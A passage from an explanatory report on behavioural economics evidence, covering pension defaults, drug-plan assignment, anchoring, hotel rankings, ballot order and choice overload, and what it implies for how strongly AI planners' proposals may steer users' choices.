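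Catching up also reduced the gain from automatic enrolment. At two of the four enrolment-only firms, employees who had to sign up raised their saving faster than those enrolled automatically. People were less passive than the first year suggested, as about half of those still at the enrolment-only firms after five years had changed their saving rate at least twice since their fourth month.

Between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years, depending on the firm. Some left before their employer's contributions had "vested", or become theirs to keep, which caused a further drop of 0.4 points. Leaving also gave people access to their savings, and on average they cashed out 42% of the balance. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it and send a cheque without asking. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the cash-out rate was about nine points higher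 among people who had joined under the new policies. Withdrawals caused the largest single drop, 0.8 points.

About 0.8 of the two points lost between the first row and the last reflects employees' decisions about how much to save, either because they refused increases or because they caught up without them. The other 1.2 comes from vesting rules and cash-outs. That loss resembles the gap between registering as an organ donor and becoming one, and is weak evidence of whether people had changed their minds about the default.

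The remaining gain in savings is modest but real. At the four enrolment-only firms, it equals 19% of what the earlier group saved on the same measure. Gains at those four firms ranged from 0.08% to 1.37% of pay, so another nine firms could give a noticeably different average. The effect on participation lasts better than the effect on savings. In earlier research that Beshears and colleagues summarise, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months and by 31 to 34 points after three years.

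### How a $250 cost can explain the inertia

Economists had struggled to explain why so many people fail to sign up for a pension when their employer offers them money. Some concluded that people behave as if changing their saving rate cost thousands of dollars. Choukhmane (2019), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, shows that a cost of about $250 can explain this behaviour if the model lets people make up for low saving later.

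In the simplest version of the model, a worker earns a wage *w* and chooses a saving rate *s*, and the plan has a default rate *d*.

- If the worker keeps the default, take-home pay is (1 − *d*)*w*.
- If the worker chooses another rate, take-home pay is (1 − *s*)*w* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of switching.

For each contribution rate, the worker adds the value of take-home pay now to the value of the savings later, and leaves the default only if another rate is better by enough to cover *k*. This cost can include the effort of filling in a form, paying attention and working out what to do. Choukhmane's full model covers people's lives from age 22 until death and includes uncertain wages, job changes, taxes and borrowing. The $250 comes from fitting this model to employees' choices at 34 American firms before and after the firms introduced automatic enrolment.

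Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar saved, up to 6% of pay. A worker who saves 3% a year receives $600 from the employer each year, or $1,200 over two years. A worker who doesn't sign up until the second year can make up the missed $600 by saving 6% that year, which also brings in $1,200. The delay costs this worker mainly a year's growth on the first contributions, so a small switching cost can explain it. Catching up is possible only below the 6% ceiling, so a worker who wanted to save 6% in both years can never recover the first year's match.

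The records from the 34 firms fit this account. After three years, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed as much in total as the median employee under automatic enrolment. At the 25th percentile, however, the automatic group was still ahead, so the default had a lasting effect on people who would otherwise save very little. The published version, Choukhmane (2025), again estimates a cost of about $250, and finds modest average gains at three years but a significant fall in inequality of savings.

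Choukhmane also followed British workers who moved from an employer with automatic enrolment to one without it. They were about 13 points less likely to join the new employer's pension than similar workers who had not been subject to automatic enrolment, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. So the first default didn't create a habit of saving. Choukhmane argues that people who already have more in a pension need to add less, and his model predicts an effect of about the observed size. Workers might also have become more passive and assumed that the new employer would enrol them too.

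### Procrastination and advice

Choukhmane's $250 estimate is compatible with procrastination, since it includes the tendency to give too much weight to the present. People with this tendency put off a small effort today even when the benefits over many years are much larger. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that had required new staff to choose a saving rate by a deadline and then changed to an opt-in plan. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher when people had to choose, and the opt-in plan took two and a half years to reach that three-month level. It seems many employees wanted to save but had not got round to it.

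An experiment in Afghanistan supports the same explanation. For *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Making enrolment the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to people's savings did. The researchers attribute most of this effect to a bias towards the present and to the mental effort of comparing ways to save.

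Madrian and Shea studied employees who joined the company before April 1998, who had no default fund and had to name one when they signed up. Those who signed up after the company made the money market fund the default for newcomers were much more likely to choose it than those who signed up earlier. Neither procrastination nor a switching cost explains this difference. The employees apparently took a default meant for other people as advice. Those who signed up later may also have been more cautious or less confident with money, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Who Is Easier to Nudge* offers some further support from two firms that changed their defaults, where low-income employees were more likely than others to change their target saving rates to match the new default.

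The effects of these mechanisms should fade at different speeds. A default that only delays a decision loses its influence as people get round to deciding, but one that people take as advice can change what they want, so they may choose the same option when they finally decide. An AI's recommendation works largely as advice, so its influence may fade more slowly than that of a pension default.

### Defaults far from what people want

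People leave a default more often when it suits them badly. Choukhmane studied 86 American firms that already had automatic enrolment and then raised their default contribution rate. Each percentage-point increase in the default reduced participation by 0.8 points and raised the share of people contributing at a rate above zero but below the old default by 1.1 points. A switching cost explains this pattern. Someone who would ideally save 1% of their pay may accept a 3% default, but a 6% default is far enough from their ideal that they switch to 1%.

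The same result counts against the reference point as the main reason for inertia in pensions. If people treated the default as something they already had, a 6% default would make saving 4% or 5% feel less like a loss of take-home pay, and fewer people should choose the lowest rates. Choukhmane shows that a model with the default as an anchor makes the same wrong prediction. Reference points and anchoring could still have some effect, but not one strong enough to outweigh the switching cost.

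In *The Limitations of Defaults*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2010) studied a more extreme case, in which a British firm enrolled 671 new employees at 12% of pay. The firm matched only contributions between 12% and 18%, which made exactly 12% a poor choice for almost everyone. Someone who saved 6% one year and 18% the next would contribute the same total as someone who saved 12% in both years, and receive an extra 6% of a year's pay from the employer.

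About a third of the employees were still at the default after three months, and a quarter after a year. At two American firms with defaults of 2% and 3%, the comparable shares were 61% and 66%. The later review by Beshears, Guo and colleagues gives a wider range, from 33% to 71%, for six groups with a 3% default. The British sample excluded anyone who had left the pension plan, so the share of all new employees who kept the default may have been even lower. In that sample, 31% moved from the 12% default to 4%, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed. On the median salary of £28,700, this cut contributions by about £2,300 a year.

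The comparison has no control group, since the firm offered no other default during the period, and British and American workers may differ for other reasons. But two experiments in the same review also suggest that when a default is set higher, people's choices rise by only a small fraction of the increase. In a laboratory study, raising the default saving rate from 3% to 15% raised the average choice from 7.3% to 9.2%, or 16% of the increase in the default. Italian freelance psychologists who visited a pension website chose 10.2% on average when the site preselected 10%, and 11.7% when it preselected 20%, or 15% of the increase. The psychologists had gone to the site to make a choice, so they resemble someone reading an AI's proposal more than they resemble a new employee who never opens the pension paperwork.

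Employees who were still at the 12% default after a year earned about a third less than the pattern among other employees would predict. Low earners probably had strong reasons to save less, so Beshears and colleagues suspect that procrastination or lack of expertise kept them from switching. High earners may also have left the default because they could more easily contribute above 12% and collect the match.

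The default mix of investments lasted much better at the same firm. After a year, 66% of employees still had it. Most of them had already changed their saving rate, so inertia alone is a poor explanation. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people know roughly how much they can afford to save but have little idea how to divide the money between funds, so they take the employer's choice as guidance. The mix may also have suited many of them, but suitability is a less convincing explanation at the two American firms, where 57% and 64% kept defaults that held no shares, against the usual advice for retirement savings.

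### Plans that people can and cannot revise

The pension evidence suggests that AI proposals steer people most at the first decision, and that the effect fades where people can easily revise the choice and notice its result. Both are true of a saving rate, which people can change with a form or a phone call and whose cost shows up in every pay packet. Similarly, if an AI system puts too many lentils in a weekly grocery order, the customer notices and can change the next one. A poor choice of fund is just as easy to change, but a payslip doesn't show what another fund would have earned. A customer who never needs to claim on an AI-recommended insurance policy also gets little sign of whether it was a good choice.

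People cannot catch up gradually in this way when an AI carries out a plan only once, such as a house purchase. Other plans are easy to change at first but become harder to change as more work depends on them. A developer who accepts an AI's choice of database can reverse it in a minute on the first day, but six months later may have to rewrite much of the program. In Choukhmane's terms, *k* grows while the developer is still finding out whether the choice was good.

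When to measure steering therefore depends on how soon a choice becomes hard to undo. For the grocery order, a researcher should check what the customer is buying several weeks later. A non-refundable flight is hard to undo once booked, so the researcher should measure what share of people accept the AI's suggestion in the first minute, when the pension evidence suggests they are least likely to resist.

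## Drug plans and anchoring experiments: whether higher stakes weaken the effect

Evidence from American drug insurance and from anchoring experiments gives some reason to doubt that people reliably reject bad defaults when the stakes are high. Choukhmane's model of pension saving implies that they would. If people leave a default whenever another option is better by more than about $250, nearly everyone should leave one that costs them thousands. Users of AI planners would then catch a bad mortgage, even if they might accept a bad lunch order without much thought.

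### Two predictions about stakes

One possibility is that people stick with the default to avoid the effort of switching, as in Choukhmane's model. Higher stakes then widen the gap between the default and the best option while the switching cost *k* stays about the same, so more people choose actively and the steering effect shrinks. For example, if *k* were spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 across the population, 10% of people would switch away from a default $100 worse than the best option, and half would switch away from one $500 worse. Nobody would lose more than their own *k*, because they would switch once the loss exceeded it.

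Alternatively, people may keep the default because they don't notice there is a decision, don't know they can change it, or can't tell which option is better. In that case, higher stakes should have little effect on what they do, and the harm has no upper limit. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, call the effort-based explanation "frictional" and the alternative a "mental gap".

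Some economists have proposed deliberately terrible defaults to get people to choose for themselves. This can work if people keep the default because choosing takes effort. If they keep it because they aren't paying attention, they end up with a terrible option, so the setter should pick the best default available.

People who don't notice a decision and people who can't judge the options should make the same choices, but differ in how hard they try. Those who can't judge the options may well try harder when more is at stake, and still choose no better.

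### Drug plans assigned at random

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied Medicare Part D, the American programme that subsidises private insurance plans for prescription drugs, mainly for people aged 65 and over. People who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, can join some of these plans for free. They pay only a small fixed charge for each covered drug ($1.30 for a generic and $3.90 for a branded one in 2020), so for them the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

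When someone in this group turns 65, the government picks one of the free plans at random and sends a letter naming it. The person can choose a different plan before coverage starts, or at the start of any later month. Only 16% did so before coverage started, and after five years only 45% had made an active choice.

Random assignment lets us put a lower limit on the steering effect. On average, 84% of the people assigned to a plan joined it, and at most 16% of those assigned to other plans can have chosen it, so the effect was at least 68 percentage points. Some of those who stayed may have compared the plans and preferred the one they were assigned. But 92% of people in the programme had at least five free plans to choose from, so most people had no more than a one in five chance of being assigned their favourite.

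Most members also accepted the default when it moved them to a new plan, so they were not staying put just to avoid the disruption of a switch. Each year, some plans set a price above the government's subsidy and stop being free. If the government had assigned a member to one of these plans, it then moves them to another free plan, again at random, unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared plans priced just below the subsidy with plans priced just above it. Fewer than 1% of members changed plan when the default was to stay, compared with about 97% when the default was to move. The second group would have had to pay a few dollars a month to stay, but that charge explains at most a quarter of the difference, judging by how members who had picked their own plan reacted to it.

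The moves affected people's treatment. Drug spending, including what insurers and the government paid, fell by 6.4% on average, or about $213 from a base of $3,329. Some people may have switched to cheaper drugs that worked as well, but even on the extreme assumption that all drugs of the same type are interchangeable, consumption fell by 2.1%.

### How little a bad plan mattered

Because the new plan was assigned at random, some people got one that covered all their drugs while others lost coverage for several. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues measured each plan's fit as the share of a person's previous prescriptions it covered, and ranked the free plans for each person by fit. Those moved to a plan in their worst-fitting fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for everyone else who was moved. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than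 people who got their best-fitting plans. Most had still not reacted two years later, although they could have left in any month.

The result was similar among the people for whom the choice of plan mattered most, the tenth whose drugs were covered very unevenly across the free plans. In this group, the worst-fitting plans reduced spending by almost 30%, or $1,112. The share who actively chose a plan was 3.4% among those with the best-fitting plans and 7.6% among those with the worst. Anyone could have gone back to their old plan for at most $72 a year. If the effort of switching was what stopped people, then 92.4% of those with the worst-fitting plans must have valued avoiding it at more than $1,040, while another 3.4% valued avoiding it at almost nothing.

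Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find such a lopsided split implausible, especially since going back to the old plan required hardly any searching. The $1,040 figure assumes, however, that people value drugs at their full price. They pay very little for covered drugs themselves, so they may value some of them much less. If they valued the lost drugs at a quarter of the price, the figure would drop to about $200, and a switching cost of $250 like Choukhmane's could explain why so few people left. But when plans lost their free status, spending on drugs for diabetes, depression, high blood pressure and asthma fell about as much as spending overall, so people were not just giving up drugs they hardly needed.

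People's behavior over time is harder to explain by a fixed amount of effort. When a plan closes, the government assigns all its members a random new default, including those who originally chose the plan. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues followed 32,852 members of 84 closing plans. If choosing took each person a fixed amount of effort, nearly everyone should choose actively both times or neither time, and only about 4% should choose actively just once, but 26.5% did. Only 25.6% of the people who had actively chosen the closing plan chose actively again, while 7.7% of those who had been passive made an active choice this time.

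In a simple statistical model of these choices, about a third of the variation in attention came from lasting differences between people and two thirds from temporary changes within the same person. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that active choices mostly follow chance events that remind people of their insurance, rather than large potential gains. People made most active choices during the annual enrolment period, when advertising and reminders are most common, although this group could switch all year. But many people ignored official letters and refusals at the pharmacy, so the researchers suspect that some didn't know they could switch or that plans covered different drugs.

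Effort could still be the explanation if acting is harder at some times than others, for example when someone is ill or exhausted. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues accept this, but point out that people would have to be too tired much of the time to act on losses of hundreds of dollars, which in practice is hard to distinguish from random attention. Their study also can't show what people would do if they faced a large fine. The people in it were poorer, older and sicker than average, and the results conflict with the British pension evidence, in which many employees quickly left a 12% default that suited them badly. People may find it easier to connect a cut in take-home pay with a pension setting than to connect a refused prescription with the choice of insurance plan.

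Someone using an AI planner has usually asked for a proposal and has it on the screen, so they are less likely to miss the decision. The drug programme is a better guide to planners that work in the background, such as one that renews a household's insurance each year and sends an email about it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues contrast their findings with laboratory and survey experiments in which people paid much more attention when the stakes rose. They suggest that taking part in an experiment focuses people's attention in a way that everyday life does not. Anchoring experiments can help show whether higher stakes make a difference once people are paying attention.

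### Anchoring and its replications

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

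In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that anchors also affect what people will pay. Participants turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy a product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. For a range of products, the fifth of participants with the highest digits offered between 2.2 and 3 times as much as the fifth with the lowest. Since an arbitrary number changed their offers this much, people may not have settled values for ordinary goods.

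Anchoring's effect on factual estimates has held up well. A project that repeated the classic experiments in 36 samples found stronger effects than the originals. The effect on prices has been less reliable. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate the 2003 results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the original study. Their objection is worth taking seriously, since a statistically insignificant result contradicts an earlier finding only if it is precise enough to rule that finding out.

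A larger experiment in Amsterdam used anchors that participants could see were random. Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high anchors asked for only 4% to 7% more than people with low anchors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

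Differences in how informative the anchor seemed may explain much of the disagreement. In one early experiment, about a third of participants thought their social security digits were informative about the product's value. Across 19 studies with real payments, anchors had a sizeable effect on valuations when they were informative or might have seemed so, and no detectable effect when people could see they were random. Only a few studies used plainly random anchors. Among the rest, the effect was stronger for unfamiliar things, such as listening to an unpleasant noise, than for wine or chocolate.

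An AI planner's figures look informative and usually are, so a homeowner who reads that a new kitchen "typically costs $30,000" has good reason to treat the number as evidence. Experiments that found no anchoring effect from dice rolls therefore offer little reassurance. The results for familiar goods are more encouraging, because they suggest that a number has less influence on people who already have some idea of what they want.

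### A month's income for a correct answer

The best direct test of stakes is an experiment with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, reported in *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023). The students answered two questions for a flat fee, and learned only afterwards that they could earn a bonus on the next two. The bonus for a correct answer was either 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, about $130. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The lab has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and students later remembered the exact amount on offer about two thirds of the time.

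For the anchoring questions, students generated an anchor from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth, which gave each of them a number close to either 20 or 80. The instructions made the number's origin obvious. Students then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and gave an estimate between 0 and 100. They earned the bonus if their estimate was within two of the right answer.

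Each extra point on the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points, both with no bonus and with the small bonus. With the small bonus, students with an anchor of 80 therefore gave estimates about 29 points higher than students with an anchor of 20, even though everyone could see that the anchor was arbitrary. With the large bonus, the effect of each anchor point was 0.017 higher than with the small bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant. A fall of about 0.14 is also within the margin of error, so high stakes may have weakened the effect somewhat, but they did not come close to removing it.

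The students did try harder for more money. They spent 24% longer on each anchoring question (121 seconds, up from 98) and 39% longer on average across all the tasks. The other tasks were trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, problems that require weighing a test result against how rare a disease is, and puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Enke and colleagues used both an abstract version and an easier-to-picture version of the disease problems and of the card puzzles.

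| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Disease problems, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Disease problems, in numbers of people | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, everyday setting | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

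Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the abstract versions of the other tasks, the data rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points, but for the easier versions the gain could be as large as 14 to 18 points. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people, mostly professional experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected a larger improvement, of about 25% between the small bonus and the large one.

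Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people override a hasty answer but doesn't give them a new way of looking at a problem. A student who suspects a trick question can check the tempting answer and see that it fails, but another half minute of thought may not help a student who doesn't know how far away Jupiter is. Within each bonus level, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more percentage point of correct answers. That comparison is weaker evidence, since people may spend longest on questions they find difficult.

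The anchoring result also fits doubts about the theory that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it until they reach a plausible value. If they stop too early, more time should reduce anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people that did not confirm any effect of time on anchoring.

The comparison between no bonus and a small bonus is less reliable than the comparison between small and large bonuses, because the unpaid questions always came first. A more important limit is that the students had to rely on what they already knew. Outside a laboratory, someone who could earn a month's income by giving the distance to Jupiter would look it up. High stakes can lead people to get a second quote, call a friend who knows about boilers or ask another AI system the same question. Any of these might protect them better than thinking longer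 about the first proposal, but the Nairobi experiment couldn't detect that benefit.

### When extra effort does help

A survey experiment on defaults found a pattern similar to the one in Nairobi, though with tiny stakes. In *Incentives in Surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019) asked 864 Americans how they had felt the day before and had them make hypothetical health choices, such as between ten years in poor health and a shorter life in full health. Some participants saw a form with an answer already filled in, which they could keep with one click or replace by dragging in another. Some also received payments of $1.29 to $3.87 that in theory rewarded honest answers.

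Pre-filling an answer raised the share of people who gave it by about eight percentage points without these payments and about five with them. This reduction came from the questions about emotions. Most people can tell whether they felt angry yesterday if they stop to think, and the payments made them put in more effort. On the health questions, which people already took longer to answer, the payments did not reduce the default's influence.

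Making people slow down can also weaken a default. In an experiment on insurance choices, a default had no significant effect when participants had to spend 45 seconds on each decision screen. Participants gained nothing by rushing when they had to wait, so at least part of that default's influence came from people saving time. Half a minute of extra thought may therefore be enough to counter a default when the information a person needs is on the screen.

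Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that larger sums can overcome a default. In an early draft on the Afghan savings experiment, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2017) report that they randomly gave 967 employees a match of 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved. The 50% match raised participation about as much as the default did. So a large enough reward can get many people to sign up for themselves, which is hard to explain if they don't notice the decision. A 50% match is also much easier to understand than the difference between two lists of covered drugs.

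Higher stakes therefore seem to weaken steering when people know they have a decision to make and could work out the answer with a little more effort. They weaken it much less when people aren't paying attention or lack the knowledge to judge. This interpretation fits most of the evidence, but it rests on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of them varied both the stakes and the difficulty of a choice between real plans.

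### Firm preferences

Most of these experiments involve people who had little reason to hold a firm view. The Nairobi students didn't know the correct travel time for light and had no attachment to any particular answer. Members of the drug programme cared about their medicines, but probably had no opinion about the insurance plans. Neither study can show whether a default or recommendation would move someone who already knows what they want. A vegetarian, for example, will turn down a recommended steak whether it costs $10 or $100, so there is no steering effect for higher stakes to reduce.

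In everyday life, high stakes and firm preferences often go together, because people think about important choices in advance. Someone buying a house may have spent months deciding that they need a garden and a short commute. If they resist an AI's recommendation, those preferences may explain it better than the price of the house. But people can also face high stakes with hardly any settled views, as when they choose a surgeon or a care home for a parent, perhaps once in their lives and often in a hurry. Programmers who reject a coding agent's plan may likewise be acting on firm preferences about their own code, or they may just have noticed that the plan is bad.

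Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) ran two laboratory experiments and a representative survey on defaults set by someone with more information than the person choosing. Whether people accepted a default depended on how closely the setter's interests matched theirs and on how good their own information was. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. A planner that preselects a plan may therefore steer users more than one that only recommends it, even if users learn the same thing from both.

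These experiments changed information and motives rather than the amount at stake, but they suggest that it is more useful to ask whether people can check an AI's proposal than how much it costs. A homeowner choosing between two heating systems may read both proposals twice because the bill is $15,000. But if they can't check anything in either one, rereading gives them no better basis for choosing, and the label or the order of the list may still determine their choice.

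## Hotel rankings, ballots and fund menus: order, number of options and complexity

An option at the top of a list is easier to notice, but the effect of its position is hard to measure because people who make lists usually put the best options first. On a travel website, the first hotel gets far more bookings than the twentieth, but it may also be cheaper, closer to the centre and better reviewed. Its bookings reflect both its position and its merits, much as an approval rate reflects both steering and agreement. Separating the effect of position from that of merit requires a list whose order is unrelated to quality.

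### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia produced such lists in an experiment between November 2012 and June 2013. Some visitors saw its usual ranking, which uses past clicks and purchases and the hotels' features to predict what each visitor will want. Others saw the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, just under a third of which showed hotels in random order. The average page listed 27 hotels with their prices, star ratings and review scores. Visitors had to click on a hotel to see more pictures, read the reviews or book.

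Hotels near the top of the list got more clicks even when the order was random. The average hotel got a click about 4% of the time. With price, star rating and other features held constant, the click rate in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points higher than in places 21 and below. The advantage was 2.7 points in places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points in places 16 to 20.

In the random-order searches, a hotel's position made no detectable difference to whether a click led to a booking. About 7% of clicks did, and the rate for the top five positions was within about half a percentage point of the rate for the lowest positions. Hotels near the top therefore sold more only because more people opened their pages. In Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also sold better after a click, but the random-order searches suggest that this is because the hotels placed there are better. Someone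 with data only from the usual ranking could easily mistake this for an effect of position on the decision to book.

Ursu also tested why people click near the top. They might expect the best hotels to be there or find it tiresome to look further down. On most pages, Expedia reserved a few places for "opaque offers", discounted rooms in unnamed hotels. An opaque offer in fifth place pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth but left it fifth-best in Expedia's ranking, so visitors had no reason to think less of it. They were still less likely to click on it, which points to the effort of looking further down. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of one place at $1.92, which is small next to an average room price of about $160 a night. One earlier estimate, from data without random ordering, was as high as $35.

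Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out people who looked at a randomly ordered list and clicked on nothing. A more important limit for AI planners is that the visitor clicked on just one hotel in 93% of the searches. The steady booking rate shows that people were equally willing to book the hotel they had opened wherever it was on the list, but it is weak evidence of how they would choose between two hotels after opening both. People who clicked far down the list may also have been keener on the hotel they found there, which could hide a small advantage for the top positions.

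If effort is the main cause of the position effect, an AI planner that shows three complete plans on one screen should produce a much smaller effect than Expedia's hotel list did. A planner that describes its first plan in full and puts two alternatives behind a link would be closer to the hotel list. First place also works partly as a recommendation, because people have good reason to assume that a planner lists the plan it rates highest first. They don't have the same reason with a shopping chatbot that puts sponsored products at the top.

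The order of options can also help the person choosing. Ursu simulated listing hotels by their estimated value to shoppers and found that shoppers' gains almost doubled. At least 40% of the benefit came from less searching.

### What voters know about the names on a ballot

A ballot paper shows all the names at once, so voters don't have to click to see the rest. California has randomised the order since 1975. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container and use the resulting alphabet to order the candidates' names. For statewide offices, the first name moves to the bottom in each successive district, so every candidate is listed first somewhere.

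In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) studied 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points of the vote, from being listed first on the ballot compared with all other positions. In primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate, the figures are shares of the party's vote.

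| Candidates | Gain in general elections | Gain in primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The gains for the two main parties in general elections are indistinguishable from zero, although the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. The gains for small parties are small in absolute terms but large relative to the few votes these parties get.

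Party labels are a likely reason that ballot order matters more in primaries than in general elections. In a general election, a voter who has never heard of either candidate for state treasurer can still go by party, but in a primary all the candidates have the same label. Primaries also tend to have more candidates, so information doesn't explain the whole difference. Ho and Imai also found no clear pattern by the prominence of the office. If only knowledge of the candidates mattered, one would expect order to matter less for prominent offices.

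Ho and Imai's reanalysis of the 2000 presidential election shows how even a random order can mislead. Jon Krosnick, Joanne Miller and Michael Tichy had reported that George W. Bush's share of the vote in California was 9.5 points higher where his name came first than where it came last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters registered as Republicans, which ballot order couldn't have affected because people had registered before the election. The order had been drawn only once, and that draw happened to put Bush first in districts with a larger share of Republicans. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places, the estimate fell to about one point and was not statistically significant. A company testing the order in which an AI lists plans could make the same mistake if it picked one order for each region, and would avoid it by drawing a separate random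 order for each user.

Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 Californian elections for city councils, school boards and community college boards, where the ballot shows no party labels. The candidate listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. Being listed first therefore won candidates about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. The advantage grew with the number of candidates, but even with only two, the candidate listed first won 53.1% of the time.

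More recent evidence gives some support to the idea that order matters most when voters know little. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used more than 29,000 Californian local elections and estimated that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. The effect was largest for low-profile offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and not statistically significant for mayors. It was also somewhat larger in elections held alongside a presidential election, when many people who don't follow local politics vote, but that difference could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference in the effect between local elections held with statewide ones and those held separately. The evidence about party labels is stronger than the evidence about voters' general knowledge.

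In elections for several seats, where each voter can choose several candidates, Meredith and Salant found that the candidate listed second was about seven percentage points less likely to win than the candidate listed first. A common explanation of ballot order effects, that voters work down the list and stop at the first acceptable name, doesn't account for this gap. Voters who tick each acceptable name in turn can't run out of votes before reaching the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well. Being listed first seems to give a candidate some extra advantage, but the election results don't show why.

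These position effects are small next to the 27-point average for defaults in the experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled. A gain of one or two points can decide a local election because many are close. But if each person chooses their own plan, a two-point effect changes only about two choices in a hundred. The order in which an AI lists plans could have a larger effect, since people may treat the first plan as advice, whereas the order on a Californian ballot carries no information about the candidates.

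### Six jams or twenty-four

In the best-known experiment on the number of options, Iyengar and Lepper (2000, *When choice is demotivating*) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for a dollar off. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 were less satisfied with their choice (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3). When the researchers offered a box of chocolates in place of payment, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 accepted, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6.

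Choice overload is the idea that a longer menu makes people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they choose. The effect has proved hard to reproduce. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes repeats of the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory, neither of which found any harm from the larger selection. The paper also pools 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with 5,036 participants in total. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect of the larger menu was almost exactly zero, but results varied a lot between experiments, so some large menus may have put people off while others attracted them.

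Whether people already know what they want seems to explain part of the variation. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite experiments in which people with clear preferences were more likely to choose, and more satisfied, when they had more options. Someone who wants apricot jam only has to find it, and a larger selection is more likely to include it. Overload is also unlikely when one option is clearly better than the rest. But overload doesn't necessarily occur without these conditions, since many people without firm preferences also cope well with a long menu.

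In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman reported another meta-analysis, covering 99 results from 7,202 people, that tried to identify when overload appears. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (for instance, because of time pressure), when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they wanted to decide with little effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant effect of larger menus. The two meta-analyses are compatible, because opposite effects in different conditions can average to zero. The later one is less convincing as a guide to new situations, since many of the experiments were designed to produce overload under these conditions, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

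Overload can also appear with far shorter lists. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. Shoppers who asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes received a message with one to four products, always starting with the one they had asked about. Among the 1.6 million people who viewed the message, clicks and purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four. About two thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never started looking through the options. The fall was greater for expensive products, so higher prices didn't make people more willing to compare them.

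It would also be natural for an AI to offer three plans. But Alibaba's shoppers hadn't asked for the message and lost nothing by ignoring it, whereas someone who asks an AI to plan a holiday usually wants a plan. If the choice overwhelms them, they may tell the AI to pick for them. Sellers notice when overloaded shoppers buy nothing, but this kind of overload would be harder to notice, because the only record would be that the user approved a plan.

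### Who fills the menu

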